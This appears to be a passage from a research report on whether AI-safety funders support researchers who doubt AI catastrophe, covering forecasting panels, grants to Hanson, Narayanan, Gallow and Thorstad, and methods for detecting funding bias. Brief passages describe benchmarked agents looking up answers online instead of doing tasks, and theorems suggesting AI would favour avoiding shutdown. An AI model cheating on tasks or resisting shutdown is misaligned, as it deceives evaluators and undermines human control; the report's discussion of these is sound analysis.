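### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Open Philanthropy granted $1.07 million for it over two years (*Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry and policy professionals, and 60 superforecasters, and the institute puts similar questions to about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that most forecasts fell well short of company leaders' warnings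 about imminent superintelligence.

The first report also contained a serious mistake. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) pointed out that the organisers had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After this criticism, the institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

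By spring 2026 the panel expected more from AI than it had nine months earlier, and superforecasters had raised their expectations the most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups may still have underestimated the pace of progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success, and METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

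The institute asked about catastrophe again in May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress. The table compares the medians in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with those from the tournament.

| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
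|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even when they assumed rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower figure for 2100 than the 2022 experts did. The 2026 panel draws on a wider range of professions, and the earlier tournament had only 30 AI experts, so the lower figure does not mean that specialists have become less worried. The comparison suggests that who an organiser recruits can affect the result as much as several years of news about AI.

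Skeptics of AI catastrophe can point to the 2% risk under slow progress, which is low by the standards of AI safety researchers. A worried funder could reply that progress has not been slow, and that in the rapid scenario the median expert attributed two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

Superforecasters are no longer clearly sceptics. They gave a median probability of 70% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. Yet almost 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Together, these views are closer to an optimist's than their views in 2022, when their doubt seems to have come partly from expecting slow progress.

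### Measurers who employ and record doubt

The Forecasting Research Institute is best regarded as measuring other people's forecasts. It published the low estimates because its participants gave them, and would have published high ones if the superforecasters had been alarmed. A funder who pays for this kind of work has not chosen to support a doubter, but it does take a real risk of being told it is wrong, and a greater one than Open Philanthropy took by paying for Epoch's data.

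AI Impacts is harder to classify because Grace both measured other people's opinions and argued for her own. Her essay is the clearer example of someone on a safety grant arguing against the standard case for AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy did not commission the essay, and it kept funding AI Impacts, which she led, after she published it.

The sceptics in the institute's studies were mostly generalists, and only two of the 11 in the 2023 project were specialists. Their careers did not depend on AI safety, so they could give a risk estimate of 0.1% without worrying about their next grant. Their candour is therefore weak evidence of how freely AI researchers who depend on safety funding can voice the same doubts.

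The institute itself depends on such money. The $10.08 million came from the forecasting programme that Coefficient Giving is winding down, and the grants should last until about early 2028. After that, the institute may have to ask Coefficient's AI staff, who have so far funded its smaller projects on AI risk, for more of its budget.

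## Academic sceptics who received safety money

At least four academics have published doubts about AI catastrophe under their own names, unlike the sceptical forecasters, who gave theirs to an institute that published medians. Safety-aligned funders paid for some of these academics' work or supported the bodies that paid them. A donor may fund a sceptic's software test without any interest in the scepticism, but one who pays a philosopher to examine the case for catastrophe has to accept that the answer may be unwelcome.

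| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason University, for Robin Hanson | June 2016 | $277,435 | Study of one kind of AI future |
| Global Priorities Institute, which employed David Thorstad | 2018 to 2023 | $17.6 million | Academic research, including new fellows |
| Center for AI Safety, which made J. Dmitri Gallow a fellow | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowships, a workshop and prizes |
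| David Thorstad | 2023 | $2,000 | Running costs of a critical blog |
| Princeton University, for Arvind Narayanan | September 2024 | $863,143 | Benchmark of AI research ability |

Open Philanthropy recommended all of these except the $2,000. The two largest sums also supported many other people.

### A benchmark from Princeton

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) with Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They regard catastrophe from a misaligned AI as a speculative risk. They think people can keep control of AI by ordinary means such as auditing and monitoring, and they would rather make society more resilient than restrict the technology.

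The funder made the grant seven months before the essay came out, but the two men's doubts were already public. In July 2024 they had argued on their blog that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy.

Open Philanthropy recommended the $863,143 for a project led by Narayanan to build a benchmark of "AI R&D capabilities", meaning how well AI systems can do AI research. Safety funders want to measure this because AI that improves AI could sharply speed up progress, and someone who expects slow progress has just as good a reason to measure it.

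The money came through a call for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) on consequential real-world work. Through the same call, Open Philanthropy paid $1,045,620 to another Princeton professor and $547,452 to a Carnegie Mellon professor who had co-founded a company that builds software agents. A user of an effective altruism forum complained that both professors were developing the systems they would be testing. Open Philanthropy's staff had said they expected most of the effort to go into measurement. They seem to have chosen people who could build good tests, regardless of their views on extinction.

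Narayanan's group now lists Coefficient Giving among its funders, along with Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton bodies. Coefficient Giving adopted that name in November 2025, so the group has updated the acknowledgement since then, though it may still refer to the 2024 grant.

The group's largest project since the grant is a public system for comparing agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine AI models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Letting a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most comparisons. On one set of scientific tasks, a model that scored 27% cost about a fifth as much as one that scored 30%.

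Some agents looked up the answers online instead of doing the task, and others used the wrong credit card when booking flights. These results fit Narayanan's view that high test scores make AI look more useful than it is in practice. They will also interest people who worry about AI systems that cheat.

The group's 2026 work is closer to the grant's stated purpose. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* offers early evidence from two case studies. Two cases are too few to show how close AI is to automating research, but a funder planning for that possibility would want to know about them.

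The Princeton grant shows that a researcher's scepticism does not disqualify a useful project. It is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to support scepticism, since the grant's stated purpose was the benchmark, and Narayanan could have built the same one if he had feared an AI catastrophe.

### A scenario the funder thought less likely

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AI will undergo a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time. Open Philanthropy knew this when it gave him a grant. Its *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) records an April 2016 conversation about his reasons, held two months before the grant. The conversation covered how complex systems usually improve and how much advantage a single innovation tends to give.

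Hanson proposed to spend three years working out the social consequences of an assumed future in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single company or state controls it. Ideally, the work would become a book. Part of the grant paid for a research assistant. The grant also includes $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added in 2017 when the university raised its charge for releasing him from teaching.

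Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* explains why it funded Robin Hanson despite disagreeing with him. Staff did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely one, and they rejected some of the claims in his earlier book about computer emulations of human brains. Their main worry was that they might later decide they should have foreseen that the scenario was very unlikely. They still wanted careful analysis of many possible futures, thought Hanson was an original thinker, and believed he would turn to other research if they didn't pay for this work.

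Hanson's grant is better evidence of openness than the Princeton grant, because his doubts about sudden change shaped the project. A funder interested only in the outcome it expected would have asked him to study a hard takeoff. But the staff also liked that he was keen to study AI that transforms the world, and they were not paying him to argue that his scenario was correct. An economist who expected AI to matter little would have had less to offer them.

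### A philosopher on a safety fellowship

The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That year it also ran a fellowship for philosophers. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* confirms that Open Philanthropy recommended the fellowship's funding. Because the Center ran the programme, this was regranting. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of the fellows' drafts, describes the aim as new conceptual research on AI safety.

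J. Dmitri Gallow, then at the Australian Catholic University, used his fellowship to examine instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with almost any goal will pursue the same means of achieving it, such as survival, resources and better technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on this claim to argue that catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence, because such a system would compete with people for those things.

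As a concession to Bostrom, Gallow assumed that a superintelligent AI has desires and that, unless its makers plan carefully, those desires are effectively random. He represented them with a function D, where D(W) is higher the better a possible world W satisfies the AI. He then described particular decisions and asked what a perfectly rational AI would probably do if D were drawn at random. With n acts available, he called an act "convergent" if the probability of the AI choosing it was above 1/n, which is 25% when there are four acts.

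Even by that low standard, he found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. He did find that such an AI would tend to preserve its current desires, leave less to chance, and choose acts that give it more choices later.

Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of three. An AI with random desires will find its favourite outcome behind the second door three times out of four, so it will be biased towards the door with more choices. Gallow pointed out that favouring more choices need not mean seeking power or protecting its own survival, although they can coincide.

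Gallow concluded in a draft posted in June 2023 that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion. He kept that finding in the later version, *Instrumental Divergence*, where he thanked Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, for comments. He still thought the surviving parts of the thesis might be reasons to worry, and he wanted more empirical work and less speculation. He therefore criticises one important argument for catastrophe but does not clearly doubt catastrophe itself.

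The fellowship gave Dmitri Gallow freedom to argue. The Center for AI Safety's *Dmitri Gallow* page describes his topic as investigating whether the thesis holds, and it still lists the resulting paper. The Center, which campaigns about extinction, therefore supported an inquiry into one of its own premises and publicised a largely negative answer. Open Philanthropy supported the work less directly, by funding the programme as a whole.

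Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the Center soon afterwards. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records a final grant of $1,866,559, enough for about a year, and gives no reason for the exit. Gallow's paper is unlikely to have been the reason, since it was a small part of the Center's work and the Center mostly warned about the danger.

### A critic at the Global Priorities Institute

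David Thorstad, who asked for outside judges in both essay contests, was then a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford University centre that studies how to do the most good. He worked there from July 2020 to August 2023. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that most of the money for the post came from effective altruists.

Grant records fit that account. The $17.6 million in the table is the total of six entries, from Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* in 2018 to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)*. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.3 million of it for hiring more early-career fellows. Good Ventures dates that award to April 2020, three months before Thorstad started. The entries don't name him or record anyone's beliefs.

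The institute probably did not hire him for his doubts about AI. He specialised in bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and information ought to reason. He said he began studying longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because it was part of the job. Around 2021 he decided to answer the arguments that AI could cause human extinction.

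In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) disputed the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Proponents usually assume that this growth keeps accelerating. If an AI took two months to design its successor, and each later version took half as long as the one before, infinitely many versions would fit into four months. Thorstad argued that such growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that the best philosophical defences of the idea, by Bostrom and David Chalmers, fail to justify them.

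The institute also published Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which criticises mathematical results that seem to prove that AI systems will seek power. He developed the criticism after moving to Vanderbilt University. In the best-known result, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, most ways of assigning rewards favour acts that keep more options open. An AI that has been switched off has only one option, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

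Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replied with a thought experiment that replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. The network now offers the most options, so the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. If AI systems behave that way, they are easy to make safe. If they would instead treat counting sheep forever much like being switched off, counting options is a bad way to predict what they will do.

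He also distinguished wanting something from being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems wanting power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

One of his reasons for thinking they won't is that language models understand human morality well. When he asked one whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. That is weak evidence about behaviour, because a system that can explain why an act is wrong might still do it.

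His employer and its funder apparently tolerated this. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)* records another $2.5 million in February 2023, after the institute had issued his paper on the singularity. He was one of many people at the institute, so his papers can have had little effect on that decision either way. The institute's director, Hilary Greaves, edited a book on longtermism with him, and Thorstad named her as a referee on his 2024 CV.

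He also refereed for Open Philanthropy more than once. When he reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, he gave a much lower probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith had. Open Philanthropy later recommended the report to grant applicants.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* later grew out of a project at the institute and another organisation. It argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, and so disputes one of the few parts of the thesis that Gallow had accepted.

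### Money for criticism itself

Only one of these payments was explicitly for criticism. In 2023 Thorstad asked donors on Manifund, a charitable funding website, for $1,000 to cover two years of costs for his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. He told them that he was often critical of longtermism and sometimes of effective altruism, and that anyone who thought the near-term risk of extinction was very high might consider him "among the worst people ever born".

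Within twelve hours Austin Chen of Manifund had given him $2,000. Chen disagreed with much of the blog but thought it helped keep these causes honest. Chen later thought he might have been too hasty and that $1,000 would have been enough. He gave the money because the blog was sceptical, but the sum is less than 0.25% of Narayanan's grant.

In the 2025 interview, Thorstad said he also had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but he did not say what it was for or how large it was. By then he had spent years publicly arguing that the risk is exaggerated, so the fund very likely knew his views when it supported him. Unless the grant was for that work, however, it suggests only what Narayanan's does, that doubt does not rule someone out for funding.

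### What Thorstad says about the donors

Thorstad told the podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, that effective altruists know they could be badly wrong and are "uniquely interested" in hearing from people who think they are wrong. As examples, he cited his grants, his job at the institute and his invitations to speak at their conferences.

He also thinks their money distorts research. When very large funders enter a small academic field such as AI safety, he said, "everybody is saying what those very large funders want to hear". Universities are short of money, so grants draw scholars towards the subjects that donors choose, and he said he had taken such grants himself. He complained that the focus on extinction makes it harder to fund work on other dangers, such as military uses of AI. Donors who made their fortunes in business, where customers soon reject a bad product, get no such correction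 when they give money away.

His own career is an exception to that "everybody", but it does not refute the broader complaint. A few critics can be well funded while most researchers in the field work on questions they would not have chosen without the money.

Thorstad was also fairly safe when he said this, because Vanderbilt now employs him. He was more careful about another source of money, the Trump administration, which had offered his university an agreement that promised preferential treatment in return for accepting its conditions. He declined to give his opinion of the agreement because he did not yet have tenure.

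## What public grant databases can and cannot show

Much of the evidence in the cases above comes from the funders' published grant records. An entry is good evidence that a funder paid a particular doubter. The records are much weaker evidence of how funders treat doubters in general, because nearly all the records leave out rejected proposals.

### What the funders publish

| Record | What an entry gives | Refused proposals |
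|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's databases | Recipient, amount, date and fund, with a summary for most grants before mid-2025 | None |
| EA Funds' database | Fund, date, recipient, amount and a short description | None |
| Long-Term Future Fund's reports | Recipient, amount and purpose, with reasons for some grants | Overall acceptance rate only |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists | Organisation, receiving charity, purpose, total, and the amount from each group of assessors | Partial list of near misses |
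| Manifund's website | The proposal, the amount requested, the money raised and public comments | Yes |
| US tax filings | Payer, recipient, amount, purpose and tax year | None |

None of these records has a field for what the recipient believes about AI.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund has its own database, which lists the "vast majority" of its grants. Staff usually add a grant within a few months, though they may wait for the grantee to announce it, and they sometimes combine similar grants in one entry. They withhold a few grants to protect grantees' safety or privacy, or because publicity would make the work much less effective. Open Philanthropy gave the example of grantees who work on contentious political issues and whose opponents could use the information to prepare. Such a grantee could be a free-market group that doubts AI catastrophe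 or a group that campaigns for strict regulation, so outsiders can't tell whether including the missing grants would raise or lower the share that goes to doubters.

From 2012 to mid-2025, the communications team also drafted a short summary of most grants. The grant investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. These summaries can be revealing even though they are the funder's own account. The page on Robin Hanson's grant, for example, records that staff disagreed with some of his claims. If Coefficient made a similar grant today, its database entry would probably not mention such a disagreement.

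In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual grant recipients, and it also removed names from some older grant pages. A researcher who doubts AI catastrophe can still be found through their university, but the page for a grant to an independent researcher may show only the amount and subject. Any count of doubters based on these pages will therefore miss some independent researchers.

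EA Funds' publicly downloadable *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025. It covers four funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which also published reports on its grants. Its report on January 2022 to April 2023 covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Substantial funding can be missing from public view. According to the same report, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on them. EA Funds has also advertised that it can make anonymous grants.

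The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the most detail about how its assessors divided the money, but some of the amounts depend on what the recipient raises elsewhere. In 2025 the fund recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and almost $1.4 million of that was a promise to match other people's donations.

The fund also publishes something close to a list of runners-up. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists what organisations would have received if Jaan Tallinn had added $5 million or $15 million to the round. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which is not on the main list, would have received $360,000 of the first $5 million. But the fund left out any extra sum that was both under $100,000 and under 10% of the organisation's request,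 so applicants the assessors disliked do not appear.

Manifund, the website where David Thorstad raised money for his blog, posts proposals whether or not anyone funds them. It is the only one of these sources where outsiders can read many unfunded proposals.

Tax filings offer a partial check on the funders' own lists. OpenGrants' *What has this foundation actually funded?* (2026) indexes 15.3 million grants that American foundations and charities have reported to the tax authorities. But Good Ventures does not pay every grant that Coefficient Giving recommends. Some come from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, which also pay grants for many other donors. A filing names the payer but may not show who recommended the grant.

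Volunteers have tried to combine several funders' grant lists in one place. When a developer announced one such site, *EA Grants Database*, users noticed that it showed no recent Coefficient grants, although Coefficient's own pages did, and that the smallest "grants" seemed to be errors in reading the data. The developer said both problems should now be fixed. Anyone counting grants from a combined list should still check a sample against the funders' original lists.

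### What an entry can prove

A single entry can disprove the claim that safety-aligned funders never pay doubters. Hanson's does, because Open Philanthropy already knew about his doubts when it paid him. A series of entries can prove that support continued, as it did for AI Impacts after Katja Grace published her objections to the standard case.

Readers usually need other sources besides the grant entry to tell whether a recipient doubted AI catastrophe. The entry for Arvind Narayanan's Princeton grant describes a benchmark and doesn't mention his views, so the evidence that he was already a doubter comes from his blog. Even together, the two records don't show that the grant investigator had read the blog or cared about it.

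The end of a series of grants is harder to interpret than its continuation. The grantee may have finished the project, found another donor or been ineligible for renewal. If a sceptical group had received an unexplained exit grant like the Center for AI Safety's, critics would probably have assumed that the funder was ending its support because of the group's opinions.

Databases rarely include the reasons for a grant, which can be more informative than the amount. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Oliver Habryka explained why he had recommended $220,000 for a year's research by Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking Thorstad later criticised. Habryka disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's work, but he thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years, because the work had produced more insight than Habryka had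 expected from that approach. He also considered it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict.

This is better evidence of open-mindedness than the entry alone, which would show only that a safety fund paid a safety researcher. But Habryka was disagreeing about research methods, and a manager who enjoys that kind of surprise might be less receptive to someone who thinks the whole field is unnecessary.

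Regranting makes it harder to tell who funded a researcher and how much each funder gave. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and Bergal, Habryka and colleagues record in *July 2021* that the fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the Long-Term Future Fund gave a researcher who doubts AI catastrophe $40,000 in 2022, about $18,000 of it came, in effect, from Open Philanthropy, whose database would show only a grant to the fund. Anyone who adds up the grants in Open Philanthropy's database and the fund's will count that $18,000 twice.

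Open Philanthropy deserves little credit for tolerance when the managers of a fund it supports, rather than its own staff, choose the recipient. It deserves a little more if its staff renew their support after learning what the managers are funding.

### The missing refusals

Suppose a funder accepts 200 of 1,000 proposals, and 10 of the accepted proposals come from doubters. A list of funded doubters would show that they received 5% of the grants. Whether that is too few depends on how many doubters applied, so the list alone reveals little about fairness.

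| Proposals from doubters | Doubters' success rate | Everyone else's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 of 50, or 20% | 190 of 950, or 20% |
| 100 | 10 of 100, or 10% | 190 of 900, or 21% |
| 25 | 10 of 25, or 40% | 190 of 975, or 19% |

In the top row, the funder treats both groups alike. In the middle row, doubters succeed half as often as everyone else, and in the bottom row, twice as often. The published list is identical in all three cases. Adding more names to it would not show which case is true, because the uncertainty is about the people who are not on it.

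An overall acceptance rate doesn't solve this problem either. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications in the period its report covers, or 50.0% excluding those it rejected without a full evaluation. These figures imply that it rejected about a quarter of all applications without one. A manager making such quick decisions might have relied more on first impressions, but the fund did not publish what the rejected applicants believed.

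Muehlhauser warned against guessing the motive behind a refusal, and he is right about any single refusal. A thousand refusals would be better evidence of motive, because unrelated reasons for turning people down should affect doubters and others about equally unless the two groups' proposals differ.

Even a complete record of rejected applications would omit people who never applied. Grantable's *EA Funds* reproduces application advice from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers said they sometimes met people who hadn't applied because they expected to be rejected. Some of these people later applied and received funding. Suppose 100 doubters have good projects, but half are too discouraged to apply. If 10 of the other 50 get grants, the funder's 20% success rate would look fair, even though doubters received half as many grants as they would have if all 100 had applied and succeeded at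 the same rate.

The economist Danielle Li told Love about a related effect in *When the Experts Are Biased*. A researcher who expects bias may put less effort into the research and the application. The proposal will then be weaker, so even an impartial reviewer is more likely to reject it. Doubters could therefore have a low success rate because they believed a rumour that the funder was biased against them, and their rejections would seem to confirm it.

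A success rate only partly applies to Coefficient, because its staff briefly consider and drop some people who have submitted nothing that a researcher could count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes open applications, but for its 2026 round it guarantees consideration only to applicants who have won a small advance called a Speculation Grant. A fair comparison would have to include the people who failed to get one.

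### Deciding who counts as a doubter

An analyst who had every proposal, successful or not, would still have to sort the applicants by belief, which is easy to get wrong. For example, Jaime Sevilla became more sceptical while running Epoch, so classifying Epoch by his 2025 statements would wrongly record its 2022 grant as money for a doubter. A single label for Epoch would also hide disagreements among its staff.

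A sensible rule would be to judge applicants' views only by what they had written before the funder decided. Two people could classify each applicant independently, without knowing who had received money, and report how often they disagreed. They would need a category for unclear cases, such as Dmitri Gallow, who rejects much of one argument for catastrophe without rejecting the conclusion. They would also need one for applicants who have published no opinion, probably the largest group.

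The missing opinions could badly distort the result. People who win grants tend to stay in the field, write more and give interviews, whereas those who fail may leave before anyone learns what they think. Suppose doubters send 100 proposals and 10 succeed, but the analyst recognises only 40 of the 90 unsuccessful doubters, along with all 10 successful ones, and counts the rest as believers. Doubters then seem to have a success rate of 10 in 50, the same as everyone else's, and the data no longer show the bias.

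Funders could avoid some of this by asking applicants for a risk estimate on the form. But applicants would suspect that the answer mattered and might shade it towards what they thought the funder wanted to hear. A confidential survey would be more reliable if an outside body collected answers from all applicants before funding decisions were made and never showed them to the funder.

### Comparing success rates

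With data on rejected applications and applicants' beliefs, one could compare the success rates of researchers who doubt AI catastrophe and those who don't. Lab Manager's *Preliminary Criterion Scores Do Not Help Counteract Racial Gap* reports on a study by Elena Erosheva and colleagues that made a similar comparison by race, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2014 to 2016, Black applicants were 55% as likely as white applicants to receive an award. Reviewers gave Black applicants lower preliminary scores on all five criteria, even after the researchers accounted for career stage, gender, type of degree and scientific field.

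A gap that large needs explaining, and nobody could have found it from a list of winners. But the comparison alone can't show how much of the gap comes from prejudice and how much from unmeasured differences between the proposals, such as their exact topics within a field.

That problem would be worse for doubters because their beliefs affect what they propose. A funder that is only pursuing its mission will look biased if an analyst ignores topic. But if the analyst compares only proposals on the same topic, a funder that rejects every study of whether the danger is real will look fair, because it rejects believers' studies too. The best approach is probably to report both results and treat research that questions the premises as a separate group.

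Small numbers also make it hard to rule out chance. In the example with 100 proposals from doubters, a funder that chose its 200 winners at random would pick 10 or fewer doubters less than 1% of the time, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to luck. With 300 proposals, 60 grants, and 3 successes among 30 doubters, the success rates are the same, but a random draw would pick 3 or fewer doubters about 11% of the time. Many AI safety funding rounds are closer to the smaller size, so an analyst would have to combine several of them, and the funder's standards may have changed between rounds.

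### Comparing what the money produced

Another approach is to compare how well funded projects turned out. If a funder holds doubters to a higher standard, the doubters who barely qualified for funding should produce better work than the believers who barely qualified. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require data on refused proposals.

Comparing the average quality of funded projects can wrongly suggest that a funder holds doubters and believers to different standards. Suppose a funder requires every project to score at least 60 out of 100. It funds two doubters, whose projects deserve 60 and 90, and two believers, whose projects deserve 60 and 70. The doubters average 75 and the believers 65, although both groups faced the same standard. A valid test has to compare projects near the cut-off, which the public databases don't identify.

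The Long-Term Future Fund could identify its marginal grants because its managers gave applications numerical ratings. They raised their standard at the end of 2022 and estimated that the new one would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. An analyst would want to compare these grants, but only a handful may have gone to doubters, and someone would still have to judge the results. If the same managers judged them, any bias in the original decisions could reappear.

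Li found a way to measure the quality of refused proposals as well. In a draft paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that judged them. Scientists often apply to the NIH with nearly finished research, so the work tends to be published whether or not they get the grant. Li matched application titles to papers that the same applicants published soon afterwards and counted how often other researchers cited those papers.

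Li wanted to find out whether reviewers favour work related to their own. She treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations anyway, so she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. These applicants differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

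Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Most of this increase was bias, meaning it did not depend on the quality of the work. But committees with such a member were also better at telling good applications from bad ones, and their decisions responded over 50% more strongly to quality. Li calculated that if committees had ignored these relationships, the research they funded would have produced 2% to 3% fewer papers and citations.

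The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li still regarded the bias as a problem because a field that seems closed to outsiders may discourage newcomers.

A safety funder could use these results to defend its reliance on insiders. People who have spent years thinking about loss of control may favour proposals that build on their own ideas and still be the best judges of those proposals. The outside judges Thorstad wanted for the essay contests might have been fairer but worse at telling a good argument from a familiar mistake.

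The comparison is limited. Li's reviewers shared a research area with some applicants but didn't have to decide whether that area should exist. Citations are also a worse guide to quality in a small field where most authors agree, since colleagues may ignore a sound paper because they dislike its conclusion. And Li's method of tracking rejected proposals would often fail, because someone who is refused six months' salary by the Long-Term Future Fund may never do the project.

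### Hiding the name or changing the belief

Experiments avoid many of these problems. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes one run inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The university invited short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists and randomly gave each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

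Scientists gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more faults. They found no sign that reviewers were marking down rivals, since the effect was similar for nearly everyone and did not grow sharply for the closest proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to very novel proposals. To measure novelty, they had a librarian assign standard subject keywords to each proposal, then calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Proposals with a little novelty scored better, but the most novel fifth scored noticeably worse. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so they could not rule out that the most novel ideas really were less promising on average.

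Safety funders might undervalue some doubters because their proposals depart from what the field usually does, but doubting catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a proposal unusual. "AI will change society slowly" is an old idea, and a proposal to test it could use ordinary methods. A new theory of how AI will kill everyone would depart further from the field's usual work.

Blinded review would protect Narayanan's benchmark from a reviewer who dislikes his blog, but it would not help a philosopher whose proposal begins by explaining why the argument for catastrophe fails. In the experiment, reviewers marked down unfamiliar ideas even when the names were removed.

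A funder could measure how much applicants' names influence its reviewers by showing each proposal with the name to a random half of them and without it to the rest. Open Philanthropy hid entrants' names in the first round of its essay contest but had no comparison group, so the sceptics' success doesn't show whether anonymity helped them. Anonymous review would be awkward for Coefficient, because its investigators normally begin by talking to the applicant.

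A more direct test would vary the applicant's stated belief. Each reviewer would score one of three randomly assigned versions of the same proposal: one with a risk estimate below 1%, one with an estimate of 30%, and one with no estimate. The third version matters because any estimate could look odd in a proposal about, say, measuring computing power. Random assignment would give the three versions similar reviewers, so a difference in average scores would be due to the stated belief.

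To detect a half-point penalty for doubters, the test would need about 430 scores for each version. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, n = 16σ²/δ², where n is the number of scores per version, σ is the usual spread of scores (2.6 points in the medical experiment) and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Adjusting for generous reviewers and strong proposals lowers σ to 1.7, which could reduce the number to about 185. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve assessors in 2025, so each would have to score more than 45 proposals to supply 185 scores for each of three versions.

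Fake proposals would also waste the time of overstretched staff, and in a small field, reviewers might recognise a project or notice that the applicant doesn't exist. Volunteers who knew they were in a study might behave better than usual. A funder could argue that an applicant's belief is relevant to merit, because someone who thinks a safety method is pointless may not work hard on it. That argument would be reasonable for some projects but weak for a dataset or a benchmark.

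A test of individual scores would also miss how reviewers influence each other. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects and then saw scores attributed to other reviewers. The evaluators were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. If safety funders' staff behave similarly, one colleague who finds a sceptical proposal annoying could lower its scores more than one enthusiast could raise them. Letting each assessor award some money alone, as discretionary grants do, would reduce that risk.

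### Tests that existing data would allow

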